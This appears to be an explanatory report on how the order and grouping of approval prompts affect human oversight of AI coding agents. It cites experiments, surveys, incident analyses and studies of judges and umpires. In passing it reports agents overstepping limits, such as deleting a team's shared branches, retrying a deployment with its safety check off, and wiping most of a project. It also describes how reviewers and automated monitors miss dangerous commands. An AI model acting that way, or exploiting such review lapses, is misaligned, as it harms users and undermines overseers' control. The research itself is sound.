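# Order and batching effects in human decisions about AI-proposed actions

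## What does it mean for the order of review items to bias an approval?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps, such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of these steps, and one person may answer dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. Order and batching effects are changes in those answers caused by the sequence or grouping of the requests, rather than by what each request would do. Researchers looked for such effects in courts, banks, job interviews and cancer screening well before people began approving agents' commands.

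### How an approval works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, the agent would pause before running the test suite, again before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests, according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026). At each pause, the developer sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action, meaning a step the agent has suggested but not yet taken.

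Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, shows an example of an approval prompt. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The reviewer can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about that command, hand the decisions over to an automatic check, or say no. If the reviewer says yes, the command runs. If the reviewer says no, the agent stops, unless the reviewer types a reason, in which case the agent receives it and keeps working.

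Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the documentation, engineering blogs and public incident reports of 21 agent products and found that 15 of them pause for a human decision while the agent works. Most of the 15 prompt for approval of one command or call at a time, such as every shell command in Claude Code, every terminal command in Manus, and every call to an outside service in ChatGPT's Actions. A single instruction to refactor a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. The count relies on what the companies chose to publish, and one researcher classified most of the material with only spot checks from a second, so one or two products may be misclassified.

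The survey also describes products as they were in April 2026. People still review agent actions, but software increasingly selects which ones they see. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives users' approval of 97% of prompts as one reason. Manual mode still requires approval for most file edits, shell commands and network use, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends its prompts to the user by default, but users can choose to have an agent review them instead. Kiro launched an automatic review in November, off by default, which passed only about 2% of the actions it examined to a person during a week of internal use.

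### One queue, four sources of difference

A queue is the ordered list of items waiting for a reviewer. An order effect is the difference between the same reviewer's decisions on the same item under two orderings of the queue, with the state of the project unchanged. If Y(i, q) is 1 when the reviewer approves item i in a queue with order q, and 0 when the reviewer refuses it, then the order effect of moving from q to q′ is Y(i, q′) − Y(i, q).

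Nobody can observe the same reviewer's decision under both orders, because a reviewer who has already ruled on a command does not see it fresh a second time. Researchers can therefore measure only the average difference between groups of reviewers randomly assigned to one order or the other. The definition does not specify which decision was right, which is useful because people disagree about that.

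Suppose the developer has asked the agent to fix a failing test and to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent proposes six actions:

- A: run the test suite
- B: edit the faulty source file
- C: install a package that the project already lists
- D: delete old branches on the team's shared server
- E: fetch a page of documentation
- F: retry a failed deployment with its safety check switched off

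D and F are harmful, and both are based on real incidents described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the branch case, the user may have wanted only their local branches deleted, and the deletion was irreversible. D is the item to watch in the following three possible orders of the six items.

| Queue | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | **D** | B | C | E | F |
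| Late | B | C | E | A | **D** | F |
| Late, after an alarm | B | C | E | F | **D** | A |

In both the Early and Late queues, the deletion comes right after a test run, but the reviewer has already handled one request in the Early queue and four in the Late queue. In a real session, it might be one and eighty. If the reviewer refuses the deletion in the Early queue and approves it in the Late queue, that is a position effect. This comparison doesn't fully isolate position, because four harmless requests in a row are also a streak, which may have its own effect.

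The Late queue and the queue with the alarm both put D, the deletion, in fifth place, but it follows a dull test run in the first and a reckless deployment in the second. If the approval of D differs between the two queues, that difference is a carry-over effect. Its direction is not obvious in advance, because the deployment may make the deletion look mild or put the reviewer on guard.

The mix of items can also change the reviewer's decision. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area, and ask for approval only when it needs to go outside it. The test run and the file edit would then normally raise no prompt, so the reviewer would see only C, D, E and F. Half of the requests would be harmful instead of a third. D is the same command in both cases, but a reviewer used to one proportion of harmful requests may judge it differently from a reviewer used to another.

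Differences in the mix of items people review are easy to mistake for differences in the people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports how often participants approved prompts for actions that went beyond what the task allowed. They approved 40.3% in the human-in-the-loop condition and 66.8% in the condition where they had written their own permission rules. In the rules condition, only actions that a participant's rules had marked "ask" produced a prompt, so the two percentages describe differently selected decisions. The higher rate therefore doesn't establish that writing rules makes people careless at the prompt, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it.

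Finally, there is the unit of approval, which is what a single yes or no covers. If the agent asks once for A, B, C and D together, under a label such as "tidy the project and test it", the reviewer can't refuse the deletion without also refusing three harmless steps. Claude Code's users reject whole plans much more often than single requests. One approval can also cover future actions. In Claude Code, answering "yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command permanently approves that command in that repository, while the same answer for file edits lasts until the session ends.

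Strictly, only position and carry-over are order effects, because shuffling a queue changes neither its contents nor the question asked about each item. Mix and unit are batching effects. In practice the four overlap. If a reviewer chooses "don't ask again" at the tenth prompt, similar prompts disappear from the rest of the queue, so the reviewer's early answers change the position of later items, the items next to them and the mix of items they appear with.

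### Detection, false alarms and the approval rate

Whether a shift in decisions does harm depends on which decisions shift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches incomplete cues for signs of risk. The standard signal detection measures apply directly to approvals.

Take 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of items in the queue that are harmful, is then 1%. That is a plausible order of magnitude. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and an automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720. (A denial is not proof of harm, and an approval is not proof of safety, so this is a rough guide only.)

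Suppose the reviewer refuses 6 of the 10 harmful items and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. The detection rate, the share of harmful items refused, is 60%. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless items refused, is about 2%. The reviewer approves the remaining 974 items, or 97.4% of the total. The other rows below show three ways the approval rate could rise to 98.0%.

| What has changed | Harmful items refused | Harmless items refused | Approval rate |
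|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.4% |
| The reviewer can no longer tell harmful from harmless | 0 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 98.0% |
| The reviewer requires stronger signs of danger | 5 of 10 | 15 of 990 | 98.0% |
| The agent proposes nothing harmful | none to refuse | 20 of 1,000 | 98.0% |

A small model explains the rows. Suppose each item leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, a number x. This number follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 for harmless items and on a higher value, d′, for harmful ones. The reviewer refuses whenever x exceeds a threshold k. If Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z, the detection rate is Φ(d′ − k) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−k). Fitting the starting point gives d′ of about 2.3 and k of about 2.05.

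When discrimination collapses, d′ falls to zero and the reviewer refuses 2% of all items, more or less at random. When the threshold goes up, k rises to about 2.2 and d′ stays the same, so the reviewer raises fewer false alarms but misses one more dangerous item (counts are rounded to the nearest whole item). In the last row, d′ and k are unchanged and only the base rate has dropped. A rising approval rate can therefore mean worse discrimination, a higher threshold or a better-behaved agent, and only the first two are changes in the reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two measures, again with refusal as the positive answer, to language models that oversee recommendations.

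A high approval rate isn't in itself a sign of carelessness, either. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 prompts would approve 99% of them. Kiro's users approved 97.1% of requests in one sampled week, but that rate alone can't show whether they read closely, clicked reflexively or did some of both. There is other reason to suspect a fair amount of reflexive clicking. Of the 203 developers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review.

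Thresholds involve a real trade, which Anthropic's figures for its automatic check put in numbers. The check's fast first stage, which errs toward blocking, stops 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped. A second stage then re-examines whatever the first one flagged. With both in place the check blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and misses 17% of the bad ones. (The second stage also reasons at greater length, so this is not a pure change of threshold.)

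A reviewer who struggles to tell safe requests from harmful ones is not necessarily at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands, not their effects on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. With so little information, a reviewer has good reason to rely on context, and the nearest context is the previous request.

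All of these measures require knowing which items are harmful, and reviewers can disagree about that. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), language models simulated a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, who labeled the same 125 agent actions. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a detection rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. Measuring an order effect doesn't depend on labels in this way, because it compares decisions about the same item in different positions.

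### When a changed decision is the right one

Earlier requests often carry information about later ones, and a reviewer should use it. Reading a customer file and posting text to an outside website may each be fine alone, but doing the first and then the second leaks the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers such requests, which a reviewer cannot judge properly without knowing the earlier steps. Reordering can also change the merits of a request. Pushing code to colleagues before the tests have run is a different act from pushing it afterwards, even though the command is the same.

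Learning about the agent works more gradually. Suppose that allowing a harmful action is fifty times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the ratio Turan chose for the worst class of actions. If p is the chance that the action is harmful, the reviewer should refuse when 50p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51, about 2%. If the prompt gives no hint either way, the reviewer's estimate stays at the base rate of 1%, and the reviewer should approve. But if the same agent tried to delete the team's branches ten minutes earlier, the reviewer might sensibly raise the estimate to 5%, and should then refuse the identical prompt.

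Experience can also have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers and also interrupted the agent more often. That pattern would fit users who have learned where problems tend to start and have stopped checking elsewhere, but people who keep using a tool may differ from newcomers in other ways.

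Earlier items can also get more weight than they deserve. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automatic check had recognised the danger but then treated something earlier in the session, such as the approval of a similar action, as consent. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, and to an observer it would look much like learning.

An order effect is a bias only when the earlier items provide no evidence about the current one, or when the reviewer infers more from them than they support. The clearest cases are queues of unrelated requests, such as those from different agents on different projects. In such a queue, a refusal at item 40 is no evidence about item 41. If the decision on item 41 still depends on whether the reviewer refused item 40, one of the two possible decisions is wrong, unless item 41 is so close a call that either would be acceptable.

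## What do records of people approving AI actions show?

The closest experiment to a direct test is one that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

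Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
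| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the check could each have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A person therefore adds little protection beyond this kind of check.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two points either way, so chance is a smaller concern than the setting. Testers may have refused less often because they had little reason to protect a codebase that wasn't theirs, but they may also have refused more often because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better, and it published the result to support the change of default. It was more guarded in its earlier account of how it built auto mode, where it called the switch "arguably a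 regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. The difference suggests a position effect, but the experiment did not measure whether any individual tester became less careful.

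The comparison would be fair if the vendor had put the dangerous prompt at a random position for each tester and every tester had reached it. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", not how the vendor chose the moment. Even if the position was random, only testers who reached the sixtieth prompt could see a dangerous command there. People who click through quickly reach more prompts in an hour than people who read them, so the testers who got past 50 may have been less careful from the start.

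Sorting of this kind would have to be strong to explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Suppose that careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands, hasty testers refuse 3%, and nobody changes during the session. Careful testers would then have to make up about 64% of the early group and only 9% of the late group. Some real decline therefore seems more likely than none, but the published figures don't show how large it is.

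It is less likely that the late commands were just harder to recognise. If they were, the automatic check should also have missed more of them, but its block rate did not change with session length.

The 5% figure is also based on few people. If refusals were no more common in the middle of sessions than at the start, the overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 testers, and so at most about 15 refusals.

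It is also unclear what changed in the testers, if anything, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts. Suppose the early testers refused 3% of those, which is the overall refusal rate among Claude Code's users. In the signal detection model, their d′, the measure of how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, would be about 0.9. If the late testers also refused 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.2, so they could barely tell the two apart. If they refused only 0.5%, their d′ would be the same as the early testers', and only their threshold for refusing would have risen. A designer would fix these two problems differently.

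Whatever its cause, the fall in the refusal rate accounts for little of the overall failure, because most testers approved the clearly dangerous command even when it came early. If the early refusal rate of 17% had held throughout, about 179 testers would have caught the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it.

### Habituation and misunderstanding

Anthropic suggests that manual review can become habitual. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps repeating without consequence. Security researchers have studied it in browser warnings and similar messages. *Safety Nudges* (2026) summarises that work as showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated warnings and comply with them less. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people habituate less to warnings that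 change their appearance. Approval prompts, by contrast, look the same whether the command is dangerous or harmless.

According to the review in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies find that people dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than is desirable. Some researchers attribute this to habituation, and others think people misunderstand the warning or the system behind it. The cause matters for queue order because people who have habituated were more careful at earlier prompts. People who don't understand a command may approve it as readily at the first prompt as at the fiftieth, in which case reordering the queue won't help.

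The low early rate in Anthropic's experiment could reflect misunderstanding or habits that testers brought from their ordinary work. The later decline, if it is real, fits habituation better.

Developers' own accounts suggest that their care varies with the situation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action, among other things. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. General accounts like these can't show whether a person's decisions get worse over the course of a day. Wu and colleagues suggest that future studies test the hypothesis that people review actions more closely early in a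 session than late.

Their survey suggests that even careful developers can be careless at the approval prompt. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often approved several risky types of action without close review. Having something concrete to look at may help, though the survey can't establish cause.

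People also do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. None of them worked in software. In their simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad action in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The participants' prompts also described each action in plain language. They spent about eight seconds on each decision on average.

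Any of those differences, or the actions themselves, might explain the gap between the two experiments. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't ask for but few people would find alarming. Only 7 let it post publicly that they were traveling. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore best read as a result for one kind of prompt in one setting rather than a general rate for human review.

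Participants in this experiment saw the actions in one of two sequences. The analysis adjusts for the sequence, but the paper does not estimate its effect separately. The two sequences also differed only in the order of actions within the morning, afternoon and evening. With 18 prompts, the experiment could not have detected a decline that begins after 50.

### Approval rates in everyday use

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is higher than the 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, but the users, the model and the actions that trigger a prompt may all have changed since then. The same users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything automatically.

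A bigger difficulty is that many users have arranged not to see the prompts. Claude Code lets them write allow-rules, and commands that match a rule run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit almost anything because interpreters run whatever code they are given. It does not make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. About 62% of users have bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

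OpenAI has seen the same thing in its internal Codex traffic, where Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in "yolo" mode. The researchers also report that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. They tested how well an automatic reviewer catches dangerous actions, but did not run a comparable test on people.

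The approval rate leaves out users who switch prompts off, because a command that runs without a prompt counts as neither an approval nor a refusal. Suppose 100 users receive equal numbers of prompts. Sixty read the prompts and refuse 4%, and forty click through and refuse 1%, so the approval rate is 97.2%. If the forty then switch their prompts off, the rate drops to 96%. The sixty are reading no more closely than before and the forty have stopped reviewing, but the lower rate makes users look more careful.

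The same departures can hide a decline in reviewing within a long session. Users who are fed up by the thirtieth prompt are the most likely to switch prompts off, so the answers at the eightieth come from more patient users. The refusal rate could hold steady while the group as a whole reviewed less and less. Something similar happens over months, because approval rates leave out sessions in which users automatically approve everything. New users of Claude Code do this in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users do it more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage research.

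Anthropic also checked real sessions for harm, which approval rates don't measure. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

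That gap weakly supports the experiment's result in a more realistic setting. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred one of them. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag different things in each mode.

### When approval fails in public

Some failures of review become public because the user complains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most come from issue pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness that someone noticed. The researchers labeled 100 by hand to settle their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

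They found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the problem was automatic approval, and in 31 it was a prompt that told the user too little (a few reports involved both). So review usually failed because nobody was asked, rather than because someone read a prompt and misjudged it.

Approval prompts can steer people toward broader approvals. In one case, Codex asked for permission to replace a word in a single file, and one of the options was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file. In another case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

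The paper attributes automatic approval to decision fatigue, the hypothesis that people who have made many decisions become more likely to pick the easier or default option. This is plausible, since users say they would face hundreds of prompts in a session without automatic approval. But users who complain rarely say how many prompts they had already answered, and people seldom post about dangerous commands they refused. The 290 reports also don't come with a total number of sessions, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any point in a queue.

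### Seven months of pull requests

The best evidence on the same reviewers over a long period comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are finished code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. Reviewing a pull request differs from approving a command that is about to run, because the reviewer can wait for days, see the full change and comment without approving or rejecting it. But these reviewers were working on real projects, and the dataset preserves the order of each person's reviews.

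The data cover seven months of 2025 and public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more pull requests written by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They then divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
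| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points. More than half of that rise was matched by a fall in comment-only reviews, and the rest by a fall in requests for changes. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The approval rates are low compared with Claude Code's 97% because most reviews here only comment.

Comparing the first and last tenths emphasizes the trend. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half, approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. A shift that consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis also compares each person with themselves, which Anthropic's experiment does not do.

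The increase in approvals has three possible explanations. Reviewers may have habituated and stopped looking closely. They may have learned, correctly, that agents' code is usually fine. Or the code may have improved, so that reviewers applying the same standards would approve more of it. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload, and they ran several checks to help distinguish between the explanations.

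To try to separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time, the researchers fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of the reviewers and the date for 46%, which suggests that experience matters more. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with a history of only ten or twenty reviews. A stronger test would compare newcomers and veterans reviewing similar code in the same month.

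The median size of a pull request stayed about the same over the seven months, so reviewers weren't approving more because the changes had shrunk. But size is a poor guide to quality, and a later fifty-line change may contain fewer mistakes than one from January.

Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the humans'. By June, the approval rate for humans had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents had risen to about ten percentage points above that. This counts against the idea that reviewers had become lenient about everything. But it doesn't favor habituation over justified trust in agents or better agent code, because either of those would also raise approvals for agents alone.

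Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approvals rose by 9 to 10 points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If only one company's agent had improved, approvals should have risen for that agent and not for the others. But all the agents received updates during 2025, so they may have improved together. The comparison also covers only 75 pairings of a reviewer and an agent. In the larger sample, the rise is clearly distinguishable from zero only for Copilot.

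The case for habituation then depends mostly on comments. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That argument is doubtful because people comment mainly when they find something to question, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers paid just as much attention. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also be right to read less.

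Even a steady flow of comments wouldn't have proved that review was working, because reviewers can be active and confident and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied widely.

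The median gap between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer in a growing backlog while reviewers spent less time reading them. The waiting times don't establish this, because the data record only when a review arrived, not how long the reviewer spent on it. Changes in when agents submitted their work could also have lengthened the wait.

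Counting the bugs found after approval would do much to show whether reviewers had habituated or their trust was justified. Defects per approved change should have risen if reviewers had habituated, unless the agents had improved enough to offset it, and should have held steady or fallen if the trust was justified. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if that quality improved.

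## Does approving one case make refusing the next more likely?

The records of people approving agents' actions show gradual changes over dozens of decisions, but not what a reviewer tends to do right after a refusal. The best evidence on that comes from other kinds of decisions. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, saying yes to one case made people less likely to say yes to the next than its merits warranted, at least under some conditions. Statisticians call this negative autocorrelation.

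Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a different case is due after a streak of similar ones, even when the cases are independent. A gambler who has seen five heads in a row expects tails. A judge who has just granted two applications may likewise expect, before opening the next file, that the application will be weak.

Chen and colleagues' main measure is b, the change in the chance of a yes when the previous decision was a yes rather than a no. If cases arrive in random order and only the merits matter, b should be zero. A lenient judge's grants mostly follow other grants, which pushes b up unless the analysis accounts for differences in leniency. Comparing each judge with their own average overcorrects. If a judge granted three of ten cases and the current case is one of the three, only two of the other nine can be grants. Chen and colleagues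 therefore used averages that leave out the current decision.

### Asylum judges

Each US immigration court assigns incoming asylum cases to its judges at random, and each judge takes them in order of arrival, so judges can't arrange strong and weak cases in a pattern. A wave of strong cases, such as claims by refugees from a new war, would reach every judge in the court and make grants cluster. That would hide any alternation between grants and denials rather than create it.

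The data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. The judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. The analysis controlled for the applicant's nationality and family size, the presence of a lawyer, the time of day, the usual grant rates of the judge and the court for similar applicants, and recent decisions by other judges in the same court. It also controlled for how many of the last five cases the judge had granted. In effect, it compared decisions that a judge made after granting the same number of recent cases in a different order.

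| Cases included | Decisions | Fall in the chance of a grant after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | 0.5 points |
| Only judges who grant 20–80% of similar cases | 80,733 | 1.1 points |
| Also, previous case within the same day | 36,389 | 1.6 points |
| Also, both cases of the same type | 23,990 | 3.3 points |

The two types are applications people file on their own initiative and those they file as a defense against deportation. The often-quoted figure of 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 either way, therefore applies to 16% of the decisions. The reasons for narrowing the sample this way are that a judge who denies nearly everyone has little room to alternate and that a recent, similar case comes to mind more easily.

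The similarity of the two cases seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues estimated that a grant made the next grant 1.7 percentage points more likely when the cases were of different types, though this estimate is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Within the narrowest sample, a grant lowered the chance of the next grant by 6.2 points if the two applicants had the same nationality and by 2.0 points if they didn't. The evidence that closeness in time matters is weaker. The estimated effect was larger for cases on the same day than for cases a day apart, but chance could explain the difference.

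The effect was stronger after streaks. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials, a large change given the overall grant rate of 29%.

Nobody knows which of these decisions were correct, so the result holds only if cases that follow a grant are no weaker than other cases. Chen and colleagues checked observable features, such as nationality and legal representation, and found that on these features cases after a grant were, if anything, slightly stronger. Those cases could still be weaker in ways that appear only in the courtroom, but random assignment gives no reason to expect this.

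The effect was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years on the bench, the median, and 1.6 points for the others. It also shrank as individual judges gained experience. In a University of Chicago bachelor's thesis, *Judicial Learning Curves and Their Implications*, Suter (2020) applied a similar analysis to 345,083 asylum decisions from 1990 to 2019. Suter found that judges alternated less with each added year of experience until about the tenth, then stopped improving. Suter's data overlap with the earlier study's for more than twenty years, so the thesis is more an extension of that study than an independent replication.

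### Loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which a computer randomised the order of the cases. They recruited 188 loan officers from commercial banks in India, with about ten years of banking experience on average, to review real applications that banks had already processed. Each session had six applications. The experimenters counted a loan as good if the bank had approved it and the borrower hadn't defaulted, so they could tell right decisions from wrong ones.

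They also randomly assigned each session one of three pay schemes. The table gives the pay in rupees, then how many percentage points the chance of approval changed when the officer had approved the previous file. Moderate officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions.

| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject any loan | Change, all officers | Change, moderate officers |
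|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | −8.1 | −22.5 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | +1.0 | −5.3 |

Among all officers, the effect appears only under flat pay. Because pay was randomly assigned, this is better evidence that stakes matter than any comparison between people who happen to care more or less. The evidence is still imprecise, since the 22.5-point estimate for moderate officers is based on roughly 280 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 35 points.

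"Flat" is also a misleading name, because the scheme paid officers to approve everything. An approval prompt creates a similar incentive to approve, since a refusal usually delays the task.

Officers who spent longer on a file alternated less. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model in which approving one file lowered the chance of approving the next by about 13 percentage points if the officer read the next file in one minute, but by only 2 points if the officer took the average time of three and a half minutes. Nobody randomised reading time, so slower readers may have differed in other ways. Officers who were older, had more experience or had been to graduate school also alternated less.

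The result is complicated by the mix of loans, because exactly four of the six were good in 85% of sessions. In those sessions, if one file was good, three of the other five were good, and if it was bad, four were. An officer who expected quality to alternate would therefore have been partly right, even though the experimenters had told officers that the files came at random from a large pool.

Chen and colleagues argue that the officers hadn't noticed the pattern. If they had, those with the most money at stake should have exploited it most, but they alternated least. Deliberate use of the pattern is also unlikely because controlling for whether the current loan was good barely changes the estimates under flat pay, which become 7.1 points for all officers and 22.8 for moderate ones.

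### Baseball umpires

When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, which the rules define, and calls a strike if it did or a ball if it didn't. From 2008 to 2012, cameras in every Major League stadium recorded where each pitch crossed the plate to within a square centimeter, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in nearly the same place. Their data covered about 1.5 million calls by 127 umpires.

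Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, and 1.5 percentage points less likely if no batter had swung between the two pitches. The analysis controlled for the pitch's location in three-inch squares, whether it was truly in the zone, its speed, spin and curve, the score, and the count of balls and strikes on the current batter.

Pitches don't arrive in random order, because pitchers react to the calls. But pitchers threw slightly more true strikes after a called strike, so their reactions would have made the measured effect smaller.

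The effect occurred mostly in difficult calls. For pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone, where umpires were right 60% of the time, a previous strike lowered the chance of a strike by 3.5 percentage points. For obvious pitches, which umpires called correctly 99% of the time, it lowered the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Chen and colleagues left out the count, their estimate rose from 1.5 points to 3.7. The count probably belongs in the analysis, since umpires are known to avoid calls that end a batter's turn, but it is partly made up of the earlier calls whose influence they were trying to measure.

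These umpires received no official verdict on their calls during the game, but umpires today sometimes do. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge calls, which an automated system then publicly upholds or overturns. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that after an overturned call, umpires temporarily changed how they called pitches near that edge of the strike zone. An umpire who loses a challenge on a strike and then calls fewer strikes there will appear to be alternating when he is responding to feedback, a confusion the older data avoid.

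### How an expectation shifts before the case arrives

To explain these patterns, Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. In the model, the reviewer imagines that cases are drawn from a small urn of good and bad ones without being put back. In reality, each case is independent.

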